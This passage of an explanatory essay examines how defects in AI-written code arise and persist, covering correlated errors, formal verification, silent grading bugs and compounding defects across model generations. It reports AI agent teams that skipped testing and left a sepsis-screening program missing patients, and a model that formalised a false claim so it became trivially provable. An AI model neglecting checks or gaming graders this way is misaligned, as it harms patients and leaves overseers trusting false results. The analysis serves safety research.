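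Even that is optimistic, because the example assumes that human and AI reviewers miss defects independently and that pull requests stayed the same size. In fact, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

### The same mistake in a thousand programs

A forecast of average defects also leaves out how those defects are spread across companies. Suppose 1,000 companies need the subscription-renewal function. If each has its own programmer, and each programmer has a 5% chance of forgetting leap day, about 50 companies will get the defect, and the number will almost always be between 36 and 64. If all 1,000 instead use the same AI model, and that model has a 5% chance of being one that always omits the leap-day case, the expected number of affected companies is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

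Real cases fall somewhere in between. If *N* companies each have a chance *p* of getting the defect, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then:

standard deviation = √(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

With 1,000 companies and a *p* of 5%, the average number of affected companies is 50 for any value of ρ. The standard deviation is 7 when ρ is 0, 69 when ρ is 0.1, and 218 when ρ is 1, so even a weak correlation makes the number of affected companies ten times as variable.

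A model's habits can spread this way because its developer trains it once and millions of people then send it similar requests. Using models from several companies helps only partly, because different models share some mistakes, as the geometry error in the missile-interceptor programs showed.

The concentration matters because harm often depends on how many programs fail together. A payment provider can help one company with a broken renewal system, but if 1,000 companies call on the same morning, most will have to wait. An attacker who works out how to exploit the flaw in one program can also reuse the attack on others with the same flaw.

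Long before AI wrote code, a defect in a popular software library could end up in thousands of programs. But a library has a name, a version number and maintainers, so one notice and one update can reach most of its users. When an AI model writes the same defective function separately for each company, the copies have no common name, version number or maintainers, and their wording may differ enough that a text search misses them. However, once somebody recognises that the model tends to write this defect, other AI systems can look for it in existing code, and the model's developer can try to train it out of the next one.

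A company can't estimate this risk from its own code, but a model developer can estimate it by sending the model a few hundred rewordings of the same request and counting how often the same defect appears.

### What a proof covers

There is a case for optimism because AI increases checking as well as code output, as Mozilla's 271 fixes to Firefox showed. But people still limit how fast findings turn into repairs. Anthropic blames its backlog of unreviewed candidate vulnerabilities on a shortage of people to check them, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*.

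Formal verification could avoid much of that work. It means proving mathematically, with a computer checking every step, that a program has a stated property for all inputs. Until recently it took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem that used Claude to verify code from 123 open-source libraries. The method had four steps:

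1. Take an existing fuzz test, a small program that passes arbitrary input to a library.
2. Compile the test and the library into machine code for RISC-V, a type of processor.
3. State the property to prove: for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code).
4. Have Claude write the proof, and have the proof-checking program Rocq verify it.

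EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude produced the proofs in a few weeks. Entry points are the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian-language site OpenNET, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. While working on the proofs, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

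A proof gives a much stronger guarantee than testing. After a billion fuzz inputs without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a billion similar inputs cause a failure. But an attacker may well choose an input unlike any of those. A proof covers that input too, as long as the situation is in the left-hand column below.

| Covered by the proofs | Not covered |
|---|---|
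| The 239 entry points | Other ways of calling the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Single-threaded programs with all their code in one file | Programs that run several threads or load code as they run |
| A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux | Hardware that behaves unexpectedly, and other processors |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that no assertion checks |

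Some of these limits will probably loosen. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar end-to-end proof for a program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

Wrong answers are harder to rule out, because somebody has to state what the right answer is before a proof can establish that the program gives it. An attempt to prove that the renewal function never raises an error would fail at 29 February, which would expose the defect. If an AI agent then patched the function to return 28 February, the proof would succeed. But if customers' contracts promise service until 1 March, the patched program would cut them off a day early, with no error message.

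AI models can write such statements, known as specifications, but not yet reliably. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to formalise a deliberately false claim: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x* + 2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model specified that *x* was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the false claim became trivially provable. The paper also cites an agent that formalised graduate-level mathematical statements. Its versions passed the computer's checks 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the examples come from academic studies.

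The Anthropic project largely avoids this problem by taking its specifications from existing fuzz tests, but as a result it proves little beyond the absence of crashes.

Bugs in software that a proof doesn't cover can also undermine its guarantee. The blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in the runtime of the Lean language, which the program depends on (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). In February 2026, Symbolic Software (2026) published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries by Cryspen, a company known for formally verified code. Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that developers need to be precise about what they have verified, and the company began revising its documentation.

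A forecaster can expect almost no crash defects in code that a proof covers, but should leave the estimate for wrong answers almost unchanged.

### Errors that don't cause a crash

Wrong answers are a particular concern in AI development. AI already writes at least three quarters of new code at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though the share could differ for code that trains models, grades their answers, evaluates their safety or monitors their use.

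Consider an invented function that reports how often a model behaved unsafely in a test:

```python
def unsafe_rate(results):
    flagged = sum(1 for r in results if r.verdict == "unsafe")
    return flagged / len(results)
```

A separate grading program reads each conversation and records a verdict. Sometimes it runs out of time on a long conversation and records nothing, and the function then counts that conversation as safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations are unsafe and the grader runs out of time on 30 of those 50. The function returns an unsafe rate of 2% when the true rate is 5%, and nothing in the logs looks wrong.

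A reliability growth model needs a record of failures, but nobody would recognise the failures this defect causes. If the company ran the evaluation 1,000 times without a crash, the rule for failure-free testing would seem to put the failure probability below 0.3%, even if every run gave the wrong figure. The rule only works if somebody checks each result, and here nobody knows the true rate to check against.

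Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the same point about software in general: logic bugs, in which a program breaks the unstated rules for how it should behave, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. As mentioned earlier, AI agents are worse at anticipating defects that silently give a wrong answer than those that raise an error.

AI development adds two difficulties. Training can partly hide a defect, because a model may still learn something useful from badly graded answers, though less than it would from correctly graded ones. Developers are also more likely to investigate disappointing results than pleasing ones. Suppose 50 grading errors raise a model's score and 50 lower it. If developers find 80% of the errors that lower the score but only 20% of those that raise it, 50 errors will remain, and 40 of them will make the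 model look better than it is.

### A month of degraded answers

In August and early September 2025, three bugs reduced the quality of Claude's answers. They were in the systems that deliver the model to users, not in training or grading code, but they show how long a defect can last when its only symptom is worse output.

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three bugs. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic's status page, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), gives dates for two problems. One affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September and worsened from 29 August. The other affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September.

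The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at its peak, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). About 30% of Claude Code users were affected. A bug that misroutes a small share of requests can still affect many users, because people who use a coding agent send many requests. If each request has a 1% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 36 has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

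Users' complaints revealed the problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that the complaints at first looked like normal variation, and that the three bugs together produced a confusing mix of symptoms. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the bugs had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

A calculation with invented satisfaction rates shows why the degradation was hard to detect in the early weeks. Suppose users dislike 10% of normal answers and 50% of degraded ones. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the share of disliked answers rises from 10% to 10.32%, and a team would need about 70,000 rated answers for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If 16% are affected, the share rises to 16.4%, and about 200 rated answers give the same chance.

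Errors in grading code can last even longer, because customers never see it run. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified is a public example. Its tests accepted some wrong patches, but nobody could tell how many from agents' scores until researchers wrote stricter tests.

### Do the errors compound?

If AI systems help to build their successors, a defect in one generation could lead to more defects in the next. The argument has four premises:

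1. AI systems write and check much of the code that companies use to build new models.
2. Some defects in that code go unnoticed.
3. Some of those defects make the next model worse at writing or checking code.
4. Each generation adds such defects faster than people and AI systems remove them.

The companies' figures make the premise about AI-written code plausible, and the cases above support the premise about unnoticed defects. It is much less certain that those defects make the next model a worse programmer. Many would only waste computing time. A model that was clearly worse at coding would probably do badly in pre-release tests, and its developer could go back to an earlier version.

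That safeguard fails if the defect is in the tests. A grader that accepts wrong patches, as SWE-bench Verified's did, would reward a model in training for incorrect code that passes the tests. The next model could then write more such code, and the same grader would give that model a high score.

A flaw in one model carries over to a new one only through something the next project reuses, such as code, training data or a grader. Developers may be especially likely to reuse evaluation code, since they want to compare each model's scores with the previous model's.

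The premise about adding defects faster than removing them is the crux, and a simple model shows what it requires. Let *x* be the number of silent defects in the code for building one generation of models. Before the next generation, developers find and remove a share *d* of them and add *b* new ones. Each existing defect also causes *c* extra defects on average, by making the model that writes the next version of the code worse. Then:

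next x = (1 − d + c) × x + b

The number of defects levels off at b/(d − c) if *c* is smaller than *d*, and grows without limit if *c* is larger. The table starts from zero defects and adds 10 per generation.

| Share removed, *d* | Extra defects caused, *c* | After 5 generations | After 20 generations | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 41 | 88 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 61 | 573 | No limit |
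| 2% | 0 | 48 | 166 | 500 |
| 2% | 0.03 | 51 | 220 | No limit |

Nobody has measured *c*. Strong feedback would be dangerous, but defects also build up without feedback when detection is poor. If developers remove only 2% of defects per generation, 48 accumulate in five generations even if no defect causes another. Adding a little feedback makes the growth unlimited, but barely changes the total over those five generations. For the next few generations, the ability to find silent defects may therefore matter more than whether they compound.

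Better models should raise *d*, since newer models have found vulnerabilities that earlier ones missed. But they may still overlook some of the same defects as their predecessors, and *d* would stay low for those defects.

### Teams of agents check less

The way companies organise their agents could also lower *d*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with nine-agent teams, each with a project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

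Teams mostly sacrificed the patients' safety. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 or less for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the model's capability.

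Agents in the Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem if they did notice. Across all the models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs did. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, the gap fell to 18 points. It fell to 17 when they adjusted for whether anyone had discovered the harm, and to 4 when they adjusted for attempted fixes. So reduced checking explains part of the gap, but agents' failure to try to fix the problem seems to explain more.

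This evidence has limits. An AI model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts and already knew each program's results, which could have made the link between behaviour and results look stronger than it was. The explanation also fit the news task less well. All the agents were Claude models, and the study measured how they traded safety against cost rather than how many defects they left.

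Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent responsibility for the whole system's safety and permission to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements. A company that relies on teams of agents to check its training code may benefit more from clearly assigning responsibility than from adding reviewers.

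### Decisions that an estimate can support

Some decisions need only a rough estimate of how likely a defect is. Suppose a company changes its website and its grading code, and each change has a 10% chance of containing a defect. An hour of human review costs $100 and catches half of defects. A website defect costs $1,000 on average, and a grading defect costs $50,000 because it can spoil a training run. Reviewing the website change then saves $50 on average, less than the $100 it costs, while reviewing the grading change saves $2,500. If the chance of a defect were only 0.5%, reviewing the grading change would still save $125, so even an estimate 20 times too high would lead to the right decision.

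**Review budgets** should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake could do as well as the number of changes. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside their output targets. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review and tracking which code humans no longer read.

**Staged release** limits how many people encounter a new defect. If a service handles a million uses a day, a defect that affects 1% of them causes about 10,000 failures on the first day of a full release. In a first stage of 10,000 uses, it causes about 100. Developers can use an estimate of the number of new defects to help decide how long the stage should last. For 20 new defects, Bishop and Bloomfield's formula gives an expected failure rate of at most 1 in 1,360 uses after 10,000 uses, and 1 in 13,600 after 100,000.

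The formula assumes that the team notices and repairs each failure. Anthropic's routing bug affected a small share of requests for its first 24 days, much like an accidental first stage, and then many more. To catch silent errors, a team has to compare the quality of the new version's output with the old version's, on a sample large enough to detect the smallest drop the team cares about.

**Seeding defects in evaluation code** can show whether anyone would notice a silent error. In a copy of the code, a team might swap two labels or drop every tenth conversation, then run its usual checks. Suppose the checks catch 6 of 30 seeded defects, or 20%, and developers have found 5 real ones. That implies 25 real defects in total, with 20 still undiscovered. With so few seeded defects, the detection rate could be anywhere from 8% to 39%, which would leave between 8 and 60 real defects undiscovered.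 Even 8 would be a reason to improve the checks before trusting the evaluation.

A team can also plant known cases in the data. If every run of `unsafe_rate` includes 100 conversations that people have already confirmed as unsafe, and the function counts only 40 of them, the team knows at once that something is wrong. It can then record the date of each such failure and fit a growth model to these dates, which it can't do when defects stay silent. The planted cases must stay out of the training data, or the model being trained may learn to recognise them.

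A company can set **limits on unreviewed changes** based on how many hidden defects it will accept. If it merges code at a constant rate, the number of hidden defects levels off when the number added each year equals the number found, which is the discovery rate *h* times the number hidden. Suppose a company merges 40,000 lines of evaluation code a year and will accept 500 hidden defects, and that reviewed code has 2 latent defects per 1,000 lines and unreviewed code has 4. If *h* is 0.24 a year, the company can add 120 defects a year, so up to 20,000 of the lines can go unreviewed. If *h* is 0.14, it can add only 70. It would add 80 even if it reviewed every line, so it would have to merge less code, review it better or find defects faster.
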